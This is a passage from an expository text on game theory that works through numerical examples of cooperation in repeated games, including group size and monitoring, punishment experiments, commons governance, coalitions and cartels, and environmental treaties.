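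If everyone works, each farmer earns r − 1. A farmer who stays at home while the others work earns r(n − 1)/n. Under grim trigger, nobody works again after the first absence, so working is at least as good when

(r − 1) / (1 − δ) ≥ r(n − 1) / n

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

With r = 1.5, the threshold for δ is 0.5 for three farmers and 0.63 for ten. It keeps rising with the number of farmers but never exceeds 1/r, or about 0.67. A thousand farmers with a δ of 0.9 could therefore cooperate to drain the meadow, as long as everyone can see who turned up.

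This calculation keeps r fixed, so each farmer's share of a day's work shrinks as the group grows. Other goods do not have to be divided. A flood warning, for instance, may be worth the same to each farmer however many hear it. If each contribution is worth a fixed amount a to every member, the threshold becomes (1 − a) / (a(n − 1)). With a = 0.4, it is 0.75 for three farmers and 0.17 for ten. Cooperation then requires less patience in larger groups, because a defector loses the contributions of more people.

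### Accidents and doubts

In a large group, grim trigger also hurts the honest farmers as much as the culprit, because its only punishment is to let the ditches silt up. The table assumes r = 1.5. The third column uses the earlier condition for cooperation in larger groups, with independent beliefs about each of the others. The last column assumes that each farmer misses work by accident in 1 percent of years.

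| Number of farmers | Lowest δ for grim trigger | Lowest chance that each of the others cooperates, at δ = 0.9 | Average years until the first accidental absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 6% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 33% | 34 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 83% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 98% | 1.6 |

The required δ hardly changes between ten farmers and a hundred. But in a group of a hundred, each farmer would have to be almost certain that the others would cooperate before starting, and an accident would probably end their cooperation within two years.

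### Information per person

The farmers could be more forgiving if they knew who had missed work and how often. In a small group, they can roughly judge this from the state of the ditches, but in a group of a thousand, they can't distinguish the effect of one person's absence from the effects of everyone else's accidents.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, worked out how much information a group needs. They assume that accidents happen to each player independently, with a probability that stays above a fixed minimum however large the group is, and that there is a fixed limit on how much a player's payoff can vary within a round. They measure information by *channel capacity*, which is the most that one round's signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about what all the players did. Dividing it by the number of players gives the information per person.

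They prove that cooperation is impossible when the information per person is much smaller than 1 − δ. With N players and channel capacity C, the average amount that a player could gain in a single round by deviating is, in any Nash equilibrium, at most a constant times

√( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N )

The constant depends on the payoffs and the minimum accident rate. In a large group, a farmer who was going to work gains almost a full day by staying home, so hardly anyone works if this limit is close to zero.

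The result depends on accidental absences. Without them, a single yes-or-no signal of whether everyone had worked would be enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because any one farmer could change the signal by staying away. But if each of a thousand farmers accidentally misses 1 percent of workdays, somebody is absent practically every year, and one more absence then makes no difference to the signal.

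Cooperation therefore depends on whether the farmers observe each other individually. The hay harvest, like a market price or the size of a fish stock, is a single figure that carries no more information when the group grows, so the patience required, 1/(1 − δ), has to grow at least in proportion to N. A roll call gives a separate signal for each person, as online ratings do for sellers, so patient players can cooperate in a group of any size. Spot checks can also be enough. If each player's conduct becomes public with a fixed probability every round, the patience required grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N.

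A large group can still cooperate if only a few of its members are tempted to cheat, because the limit applies to the average player. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller and many buyers, where watching the seller is enough to sustain cooperation.

### Punishing everyone or only the culprit

In the price wars that Green and Porter described, all the firms suffer together. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that such collective punishments fail in large groups, even if everyone can see exactly who did what, unless 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with group size, where δ is the discount factor.

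Suppose each of 100 farmers misses work by accident in 10 percent of years, and they all stop working for good if too many are absent at once. About ten absences are normal, so an eleventh is weak evidence of cheating. As with false alarms at the filling stations, collective punishment can sustain cooperation only if one defection makes the punishment more than 1 + g times as likely, or about three times here. To meet that condition, the farmers would have to wait until at least 30 of them were absent before punishing, which happens by accident about once in 40 million years. Such a rare punishment would deter only farmers who cared about the meadow tens of millions of years from now.

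Alternatively, they could agree that anyone who is absent owes the others a day's work. No farmer then gains by staying at home, however large the group is. Accidental absences leave the group no worse off overall, because the other farmers receive the work owed. They only need to be able to exclude anyone who refuses to do it.

Large cartels seem to work in a similar way. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers and monitors their sales. If producers break its rules, it can have their sugar shacks searched, impound their syrup and eventually seize their farms. But the federation has the government's approval, so it doesn't rely only on its members' self-interest.

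### Paying to punish free riders

Each group member would prefer to leave targeted punishment to someone else. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested whether people would punish anyway. Participants played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round. Every token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. A lone free rider earned 44, while the others earned 24 each.

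In some rounds, members could then see each other's contributions and pay to punish. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The first point cost the punisher one token, and heavier punishments cost more per point. If the three contributors each assigned the free rider one point, the free rider's earnings fell from 44 to 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

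Participants knew the game lasted exactly ten rounds, and they could not track individual contributors from one round to the next. In some sessions the groups also changed every round. By backward induction, purely selfish participants would never have punished or contributed.

Without punishment, contributions declined, and between 53 and 75 percent of participants contributed nothing in the last round. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes this kind of decline to the many people who contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than the others. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the tokens. In groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of participants contributed everything even in the last round.

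Fehr and Gächter think that people punish because free riding makes them angry. If so, anger makes the threat of punishment credible, which gives a selfish person good reason to contribute. But this cooperation would not be stable in a group of purely selfish people, since none of them would pay to punish.

People sometimes punish contributors as well as free riders. Punishing contributors is called *antisocial punishment*. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 participant pools around the world. In some pools, participants punished high contributors as much as low contributors, and in some of those pools this cancelled the benefit of punishment for cooperation. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those who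 often punished contributors, while students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, but a comparison of 16 pools cannot show that either causes it.

Even well-aimed punishment may do more harm than good. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, which ranged from 2 to 20. They tested each set of rules with and without punishment. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent. But after losses from punishing and being punished, groups with punishment achieved 63 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 71 percent for groups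 without it. The drop in the second wave was smaller, from 72 to 68 percent, and could be due to chance.

The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages, depending on the rules. In the second wave, punishment lowered the gains from 72 to 40 percent under one set of rules and raised them from 63 to 81 percent under another. Whether members could chat was by far the best predictor of how well groups did with punishment. Longer games made punishment more effective only if members could chat. Group size was not among the six most important features, and the damage done per token spent on punishing hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics to predict the results of the second wave. On average, their forecasts were barely more accurate than assuming the same result for every set of rules.

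### Monitoring and sanctions in real commons

Real communities can discuss and choose their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that shared pastures, forests, irrigation canals and fishing grounds. Some had managed these resources for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced this rule kept half of the fines, which gave him a personal reason to look for violations.

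Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements for sharing a resource, the users either watched each other or appointed monitors who answered to them. These arrangements also tended to include *graduated sanctions*, mild for a first offence and harsher for repeat offences. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that the farmers, fishers and herders Ostrom studied do not seem to have been motivated to cooperate by fear that the whole arrangement would break down.

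Graduated sanctions make sense when members sometimes miss work by accident. Suppose honest farmers miss the annual workday 10 percent of the time. If the group expels anyone who is absent once, it loses a tenth of its honest members in the first year. If it expels people only after three absences in a row, an honest farmer can expect to stay for about 1,100 years, while someone who never works is expelled after three years. A farmer could still avoid expulsion by working only every third year, but fines for the first two absences would discourage this.

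Ostrom also described failures, such as the fishing grounds off Bodrum in Turkey, where users failed to agree on effective limits as more boats arrived. Her conclusions come from comparing cases rather than experiments, so it is hard to tell how much each rule contributed. Communities that were already good at cooperating may have found it easier to set up monitoring.

### A resource that responds to its users

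We have so far assumed that the meadow is equally productive every year, but neglected ditches silt up, and a defection this year may make cooperation less valuable next year. Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) studied this feedback in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*. In a *stochastic game*, the players' moves in one round affect which game they play in the next.

Two farmers play the donation game. On a dry meadow, a farmer who works loses 1 and the other gains 2. On a wet meadow, the one who works still loses 1, but the other gains only 1.2. The meadow is dry after a year in which both worked and wet after any other year. Both farmers use win-stay-lose-shift, so they work if both made the same choice the year before. The table shows what happens if one of them stays at home in year 1.

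| Year | What they do (she, he) | Meadow | Her payoff | Her payoff if she had worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home, work | Dry | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Home, home | Wet | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Work, work | Wet | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | Work, work | Dry | 1 | 1 |

Over the first three years she earns 2.2 instead of 3. If the meadow had stayed dry, she would have earned 1 in year 3 and broken even. If the benefit is b₁ when the meadow is dry and b₂ when it is wet, very patient players stick to win-stay-lose-shift when 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. If the benefit is always b, they need b ≥ 2c.

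Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation stayed low when the benefit was fixed at 2 or 1.2, but came close to 100 percent when the benefit depended on what players had done. They found the same pattern in a four-player public goods game with multipliers of 1.6 and 1.2.

Under grim trigger, the feedback doesn't change the threshold on a dry meadow, which is c/b₁, or 0.5, because a defector's later payoffs are zero either way. On a meadow that is always wet, the threshold is 1/1.2, or 0.83. But if a year of joint work makes the meadow dry again, the threshold on a wet meadow is also 0.5, because cooperating now earns the farmers the higher payoffs of a dry meadow in later years.

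Cooperation also depends on how quickly defection damages the resource. In another four-player game, the multiplier could fall from 1.6 to as low as 1. Players cooperated 90 percent of the time when any defection reduced it to the minimum at once, 77 percent when it fell gradually and 68 percent when the damage was delayed. When defection did no damage, they cooperated 15 percent of the time.

These players always knew the state of the resource. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) found that players need this knowledge to cooperate in some games, but cooperate most without it in others.

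### Grabbing what is left

This feedback helps because the farmers can preserve or restore the meadow by working. If a wet meadow never recovered, two farmers with a δ of 0.75 could cooperate while it was dry, but a single accident would leave it wet permanently, and their δ would then be below the threshold of 0.83. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated a game in which any defection might permanently end all profitable interaction. Average payoffs were highest when this risk was small but not zero, presumably because a small risk discourages defection while a large one makes every mistake too damaging.

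A collapse that people can't prevent has the opposite effect. Suppose two fishers can each catch 3 a year without harming the stock. Either could instead take all the fish at once, leaving none for later, for a catch worth 20. With δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 to each. Now suppose they learn of a disease that has a 15 percent chance of wiping out the stock each year. Their effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and restraint is worth only about 12.8. Each would now rather take the 20, and has to do it before the other does.

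Scarcity can have this effect even without disease. If a bad season halves the stock, grabbing everything is worth 10. But if the smaller stock also grows back so slowly that each fisher can safely catch only 0.8 a year, restraint is worth 8. Grabbing everything is then worth less than before the bad season, but more relative to the value of restraint.

### Reaching a target together

Sometimes a group can prevent a collapse only if its members contribute enough in total. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability they knew in advance.

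| Probability of loss if the group fails | Expected money each if nobody pays | Money each if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90 percent risk, a student who expects the others to pay €100 in total should pay the last €20, because paying nothing would leave the student with an expected €4. Everyone paying their share is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game has a known end. But nobody paying is also an equilibrium, and students had reason to hold back, hoping others would make up the difference. Half of the groups failed, though only narrowly.

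A student's payment matters this much only because everyone knows the target. If the target were instead equally likely to be any amount from €60 to €180, and the others paid €100, a student who paid €20 would raise the group's chance of success only from a third to a half. She could expect to keep €11, compared with €16 if she paid nothing. The group would still be better off if everyone paid €20 than if nobody did, but each member would again be tempted to free-ride.

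*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups facing a collective risk did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. The messages helped members keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, except for committed free riders, whose behaviour did not change.

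## Coalitions inside a larger group

So far we have mostly checked whether one player would gain by deviating alone. Members of a group may also gain by changing their behaviour together, which is called a *joint deviation*.

In an example from Moreno and Wooders (1996), *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, player 3 wins a penny from each of them. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if either of the first two switches alone, the three choices still don't match. But if both switch to tails, each wins a penny instead of losing one.

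In a single round, an outcome is in the *core* if no group of players could make all its members better off using only its own moves. The core can be empty, in which case every possible agreement gives some group a reason to break it.

### Whether the deviators can trust each other

Some joint deviations are not much of a threat because their members would have reason to break them. Two filling stations that compete for a single week would both gain by agreeing to charge high prices, but each would then want to undercut the other. In 1959 Robert Aumann defined a *strong equilibrium* as one from which no group can gain by any joint deviation. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium.

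Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a less demanding test in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (1987). An agreement is *coalition-proof* if no group would gain from a self-enforcing joint deviation. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group among the deviators would gain from a further self-enforcing deviation. Mutual defection passes this test in the single-round prisoner's dilemma.

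In the penny game, the switch to tails is self-enforcing because players 1 and 2 then win as much as they can. Moreno and Wooders show that such deals upset every Nash equilibrium of this game. In the agreement that survives, players 1 and 2 toss a coin that player 3 can't see and both play the result, while player 3 chooses at random. Everyone then breaks even on average. If all three chose at random separately, player 3 would win a penny per round on average, so the other two gain from cooperating entirely at player 3's expense.

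### Punishing a scapegoat

Repetition makes it possible to punish joint deviations. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) shows this with an example in which three people choose each month which two of them will share a room. The person left without a roommate gets a payoff of 1 that month.

| Who shares | Ann | Bella | Carol | Pair that would gain this month by moving in together | Who lives alone from next month if they do |
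|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bella | 3 | 2 | 1 | Bella and Carol | Bella |
| Ann and Carol | 2 | 1 | 3 | Ann and Bella | Ann |
| Bella and Carol | 1 | 3 | 2 | Ann and Carol | Carol |

The core is empty because some pair would always gain by moving in together. The last column shows how a plan for future months can prevent such moves. If Bella leaves Ann for Carol, she gets 3 this month, but then Ann and Carol share permanently and Bella gets 1 a month. She gets 2 a month if she stays with Ann, so she stays if δ is at least 1/2. By the same calculation, Ann stays in the second row and Carol stays in the third, so the punishments are credible.

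Carol would gain from Bella's move both now and later, but she can't carry it out without Bella. A joint deviation needs the consent of everyone involved, so punishing one member, the *scapegoat*, is enough to deter it, and the others can go unpunished.

Ali and Liu call a plan a *perfect coalitional equilibrium* if no group can ever make all its members better off by deviating for one round, given how everyone will behave afterwards. They prove that if no two players have fully aligned interests, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost every outcome allowed by the ordinary folk theorem, which requires only that no individual gain by deviating.

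In a companion note, *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026), Ali and Liu show that the plan needs only one punishment per player, rather than one for every possible group, as long as every joint deviation includes someone whose own punishment would deter them. With ten players, the plan needs only ten punishments, although the players can form 1,023 groups, counting single players.

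There are two exceptions:

- **Fully aligned interests.** Suppose one player's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of another's, plus a constant. Any punishment that hurts one then hurts the other too, so nobody can play them off against each other. If two such players each get 1 from one pair of moves and 0 from all others, no threat can keep them from choosing the better pair. With patient players, even a slight conflict of interest is enough to remove this protection.
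- **Symmetric punishments.** Grim trigger fails here for the same reason that it isn't renegotiation-proof. At δ = 0.9, even a one-week truce in the price war raises each owner's total from 10 to 12. Letting the victim undercut the cheat for a week, which solved the renegotiation problem, works here too, because the victim earns more that week than he could from any truce.

The theory assumes that deviators can agree on what to do this round and trust each other to do it, but cannot commit to later rounds or change what everyone expects to happen next. Assuming that trust may give them too much power, so Ali and Liu also studied a version that adds Bernheim and colleagues' test. The test did not change what very patient players could sustain.

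### Paying each other in secret

If deviators can pay each other, they might compensate the scapegoat. Whether this works depends on who can see the payments.

In another of Ali and Liu's examples, a firm buys 10 units of a good each month from two suppliers with no costs. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm, and either supplier could provide all 10. In a single month, the only core outcome gives the firm the whole $10. If supplier 2 received anything, the firm and supplier 1 could trade without supplier 2 and split that money.

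Now suppose the firm and the two suppliers meet every month with δ = 2/3 and agree that the firm keeps $4 and each supplier gets $3. When payments are public, they can enforce this split with a rule about deals between the firm and one supplier. If a deal gives the firm $4 or more that month, the firm keeps the full $10 in all later months. If it gives the firm less than $4, everyone ignores it and returns to the agreement. The table shows discounted totals.

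| | Firm | Supplier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the agreement | 12 | 9 |
| Public deal, firm takes $4 this month | 24 | 6 |
| Public deal, firm takes $3 this month | 11 | 13 |
| Secret deal, firm takes nothing this month | 20 | 10 |

If the firm and supplier 1 make a public deal, one of them always loses, because who gets punished depends on who got the money. If the payment is secret, supplier 2 can see that they made a deal but not how they divided the $10. Suppose any deal now leads to the firm keeping everything in later months. The firm can then give supplier 1 the whole $10 this month, and both gain.

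No other response works either. Let w be the lowest discounted total that any stable plan ever leaves the firm and supplier 1 between them. If they make a deal, they get 10 this month and at least (2/3)w afterwards, and they can divide this however they like. They will refuse to deviate only if

w ≥ 10 + (2/3)w

This means w ≥ 30, the entire profit from every month, so supplier 2 gets nothing. The same reasoning applies to the firm and supplier 2, so supplier 1 gets nothing either. Each supplier might like the chance to make a secret deal, but because both have it, the firm gets all the profit.

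Ali and Liu prove more generally that a group whose members can pay each other secretly gets at least as much in total as it could secure as a single player. Public payments, by contrast, make it possible to divide even players whose interests would otherwise be fully aligned, because a payment from one to the other helps one and hurts the other.

Secret payments are less powerful if some of the money is lost on the way, for instance to an intermediary. Ali and Liu note that a group may then gain in total but be unable to divide the gain so that every member benefits. In the example, supplier 1 needs more than $9 to accept the secret deal. If the firm can't pay out more than the $10 it makes that month, a loss of 10 percent is enough to prevent the deal.

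### Who joins a cartel or treaty

A company can also stay out of a cartel and benefit from the high price without restricting its own sales. In 1983 d'Aspremont and colleagues analysed this problem using two conditions. A coalition is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. Economists now also apply these conditions to environmental treaties.

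One of the two models in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018), a standard emissions model, shows how restrictive these conditions can be. Suppose there are n countries, and each unit of emissions that one of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. Cutting a units costs a country a²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The m members then choose the cuts that maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own.

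An outsider cuts 1 unit, because beyond that point another unit costs it more than 1. A member cuts m units, because each unit is worth m to the members together. If one member leaves:

- It saves m²/2 − 1/2 in costs.
- It loses m − 1 because it cuts less itself.
- It loses another m − 1 because each of the m − 1 remaining members now cuts one unit less.

Staying is at least as good when

(m² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(m − 1)

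For m above 1, dividing both sides by m − 1 gives m + 1 ≤ 4, so no stable coalition has more than three members, regardless of the number of countries. If a unit were worth c to each country instead of 1, every term would be multiplied by c², so the limit would still be three.

With ten countries, the payoffs are:

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of a member who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
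| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each country gets a payoff of 9.5. A member of a three-country treaty is indifferent between staying and leaving, and Karp and Sakamoto assume that indifferent countries take part. The treaty achieves 12 percent of the possible gains from cooperation among ten countries, and about 0.1 percent among a hundred. Barrett likewise concluded from two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

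### Why the limit is three

The limit depends on how quickly the cost of further cuts rises. Karp and Sakamoto replace the exponent 2 in the cost function with a number γ, so that cutting a units costs a^γ/γ. If γ is above 2, the stable coalition has only two members. As γ approaches 1, it grows to include every country. By their formula, it still has only three members at γ = 1.5, five at γ = 1.1 and 22 at γ = 1.01, provided there are that many countries.

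When the cost of further cuts rises slowly, members respond strongly to changes in the coalition's size. At γ = 1.1, if one of five members leaves, the other four reduce their cuts by 89 percent. In the quadratic model, if one of three members leaves, the other two reduce theirs by only a third. This response acts as retaliation against the member that leaves, even in a single round, and harsher retaliation can sustain a larger coalition.

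In another version, the response is all-or-nothing. Each of 100 countries can either pay 1 to eliminate its emissions or do nothing, and each country that eliminates its emissions provides a benefit of 0.1 to every country. With ten members, the coalition's total benefit from one member's action just covers the cost of that action. If one member leaves, the benefit falls below the cost and the other nine stop too, so the stable coalition has ten members. But size is a poor measure of success here, because the members only break even while each of the 90 outsiders gains 1.

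If emissions did more damage in this version, fewer members would be enough to make the treaty worthwhile, so the stable coalition would be smaller. Some economists concluded from such results that countries cooperate least when they would gain the most from it. Karp and Sakamoto point out that this conclusion depends on the exact form of the costs and benefits and doesn't hold in general.

### Holding a larger treaty together

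Repetition can support larger treaties. Suppose all ten countries in the quadratic model belong to a treaty, and if any country leaves, only a three-member treaty remains from the next round on. A country that leaves gets 81.5 in that round and at most 15.5 in each later round, while a country that stays gets 50 per round. Countries therefore stay if the discount factor δ is at least 0.48.

But the other nine would have to carry out that threat. They could keep their treaty going without the defector and get 41.5 each, far more than the 11.5 or 15.5 they would get under a three-member treaty. This is the renegotiation problem again. Barrett's second model, a repeated game in which agreements must be renegotiation-proof, still gives a pessimistic result.

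*Minimum-participation rules* rely on a similar threat. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten countries join. A country that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, so each country joins if it expects the others to. But once a country has refused, the other nine would gain by dropping the rule and going ahead. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since a single country can't bring the treaty into force. Actual rules usually require much less than full participation. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 countries to join before it took effect, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

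Trade sanctions reduce the gain from staying out of a treaty. A country gains 31.5 by leaving the ten-country treaty, so it has no reason to leave if each of the nine remaining members can impose a loss of 3.5 on it. William Nordhaus used a simple model in 2015 to argue that countries may need such sanctions to deal with climate change. But sanctions can also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements instead, for instance on individual gases.

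Karp and Sakamoto show that patient countries may be able to sustain a large treaty without sanctions or long-term commitments. In their model, any member can reopen negotiations at the start of a round. A new treaty then forms, and nobody knows in advance how large it will be or who will belong to it. Members of a small treaty soon abandon it, since at worst they will end up in another small one. Members of a large treaty may prefer to keep it, because renegotiating could leave them with a small one.

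This requires what Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism". If countries think another large treaty is very likely, they will leave the current one, hoping to free-ride on the next. If they think it very unlikely, they will settle for a mediocre treaty instead of trying again. The model can explain why some negotiations succeed after several failures while others never do, but because many different beliefs are possible, it doesn't predict which will succeed.

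### Treaties in practice

Countries cooperate more than the quadratic model suggests. Karp and Sakamoto cite a database of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements from 1800 to 2018, though this includes 512 amendments and 224 protocols. Some of these agreements have many members and have helped reduce cross-border pollution. Members usually comply even when a treaty has no explicit sanctions.

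Compliance with a treaty is weak evidence that it changed what countries did. Governments may sign only treaties that require what they already planned to do, and those that expect to miss their targets can stay out or leave. Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, when its emissions were far above its target. Cartels also have trouble with outsiders, as the earlier case studies of breakdowns showed.

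### Cohesion at someone else's expense

Countries outside an emissions treaty benefit from its members' cooperation, but cooperation within a group often harms outsiders. A cartel's customers pay more when its members keep to their agreement, and a country facing trade sanctions may be worse off than if there had been no treaty.

Ali and Liu's analysis of the labour market shows that making wages public can strengthen either workers or firms against the other side. If only the employer and employee know a wage, a firm can secretly offer a worker better terms to break ranks, and wages settle at the level single-round competition would produce. If wages are public, patient workers can punish anyone who undercuts them, or patient firms can punish anyone who poaches from them.

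Making wages public helps workers if there are many of them, or if each additional worker adds much less to a firm's revenue than the one before. In these cases, competition would otherwise push wages down, and transparency lets workers hold out together for more. If workers are scarce, competition would push wages up, and transparency helps firms collude to keep them low. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson used a different model, based on bargaining with incomplete information, and found that wage transparency puts workers at a disadvantage.

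## Outside options, shifting power and the value of waiting

In most of the models so far, every round is alike and nobody can leave. But in practice an owner may sell the business, a holiday may triple a week's sales, and one side of a relationship may grow much stronger than the other.

### Leaving after a defection

Grim trigger deters undercutting because the cheat earns the mutual-defection payoff of 0 for ever. Suppose an owner can instead close her station and take a job that pays v per round on the normalised scale. She could undercut once, collect 1 + g and leave. Cooperating is at least as good when

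1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + δv / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ g / (1 + g − v)

| Outside option (v) | Weekly income outside | Lowest δ that deters when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | $2,600 | 0.83 |
| 1 | $3,000 | No δ below 1 |

A good outside option therefore makes cheating more attractive, but it also protects victims. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a player who has defected on a grim-trigger partner can only keep defecting, unless players can change partners. A player can also leave instead of retaliating. According to the same paper, Vanberg and Congleton found that a strategy of this kind did better than tit-for-tat in tournaments like Axelrod's.

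Permanent defectors earn 0 from each other, so anyone who leaves for a slightly higher payoff does better. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) shows that even a tiny exit payoff therefore makes a population of defectors unstable. But a population in which everyone leaves can then be stable. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, found that the option to leave helps cooperation when the payoff from living alone is neither too high nor too low. Presumably people put up with defectors if it is too low and don't fear losing a partner if it is too high.

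Exit also limits extortion, which works through long-run averages. A neighbour who can leave may undercut the extortioner in a week when she goes high, then leave for good. That week he earns 4 more than under mutual defection, and she earns 1 less. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (2026) works out what one player can still enforce with the filling stations' payoffs. For example, an owner who always goes high ensures that twice her total profit plus three times his equals 15 for each week the relationship is expected to last. Fixing this weighted sum is much weaker than extortion, which ties her gains to a multiple of his.

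### Making a new start costly

A cheat's outside option is often another partner. The cheat can then start afresh every week, like a fuel trader who returns under a new name, unless a bad reputation follows or changing partners is difficult.

Suppose finding a new partner costs c. Someone who cheats gains g now, then pays c in the next round to start a relationship as good as the old one. They do at least as well by staying honest when δc ≥ g. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, c must be at least 1.11, or about $2,200.

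If new partners are easy to find, starting small can have the same effect. Suppose new partners trade at a tenth of the usual stakes for the first two weeks and at full stakes after that. An established relationship is worth 10, while a new one is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 8.1 = 8.29. Cheating at full stakes brings 2 now and a new relationship next week, for a total of about 9.46, so it is no longer better than continuing to cooperate. Cheating during the first two weeks is also worse than cooperating. A small start also reduces the loss from meeting a permanent defector to a tenth of what it would be at full stakes.

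The drawback is that honest people who change partners also lose 1.71. Two newcomers who trusted each other would both gain by skipping the small start, but if every new pair did this, cheats would again lose nothing by moving on.

### When today's temptation is unusually large

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) models a cartel in which demand varies and every firm sees current demand before setting its price. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom wins more sales than usual, but its punishment comes in later periods, when demand is expected to be ordinary. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain when the immediate gain from undercutting is large relative to the expected future loss from punishment.

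Take two firms that split their customers equally. Either could win all of them by charging a cent less, so the gain from cheating equals what a firm earns by cooperating. In quiet weeks that is 0.5 and in busy weeks 1.5. Both kinds of week are equally likely, whatever happened the week before. If the punishment is permanent competition, cheating costs an average of 1 in every later week, so cooperation requires

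this week's profit ≤ δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.33 in quiet weeks and 0.6 in busy ones. At δ = 0.55, a firm that cheats in a busy week gains 1.5 immediately and loses about 1.22 in discounted future profit. The firms can't compete in busy weeks and cooperate only in quiet ones, because future cooperation would then be worth too little to prevent cheating in quiet weeks too.

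They can instead agree on a lower price for busy weeks. If that price earns each firm 0.78 instead of 1.5, neither gains by undercutting it, and the high price in quiet weeks also remains stable. An outsider might mistake the lower price for a breakdown of the cartel, although nobody has cheated. Green and Porter's price wars also occur without cheating, but they start when the firms see a low price they can't explain.

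This result depends on booms being short. If one busy week is usually followed by another, future cooperation is also worth more during a boom, and cooperation is most likely to break down when firms expect demand to fall.

### Why a declining side may fight

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because they have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Another reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a settlement would benefit both sides but neither can bind itself to keep it.

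Suppose two sides share an income of 1 per round, worth 10 in total at δ = 0.9. A fight destroys a tenth of this, and the winner takes the remaining 9 for good. A side with an 80 percent chance of winning can expect 7.2 from fighting, and the other 1.8. If their strength never changes, any settlement that gives the stronger side between 7.2 and 8.2 is at least as good for both as fighting.

Suppose the stronger side's chance of winning will fall in the next round and then stay the same. It can get at most the whole income of 1 this round. What it gets later depends on how the two sides then divide the 1 they save by not fighting.

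| Its chance from next round | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting if the rising side later keeps the whole saving | Value of waiting if the declining side later keeps the whole saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

If the declining side's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent, it fights now. The rising side would promise it more, but once strong, the rising side could do better by breaking the promise and fighting. If the chance will fall only to 70 percent, the rising side can prevent a fight by leaving the declining side at least 59 percent of the saving.

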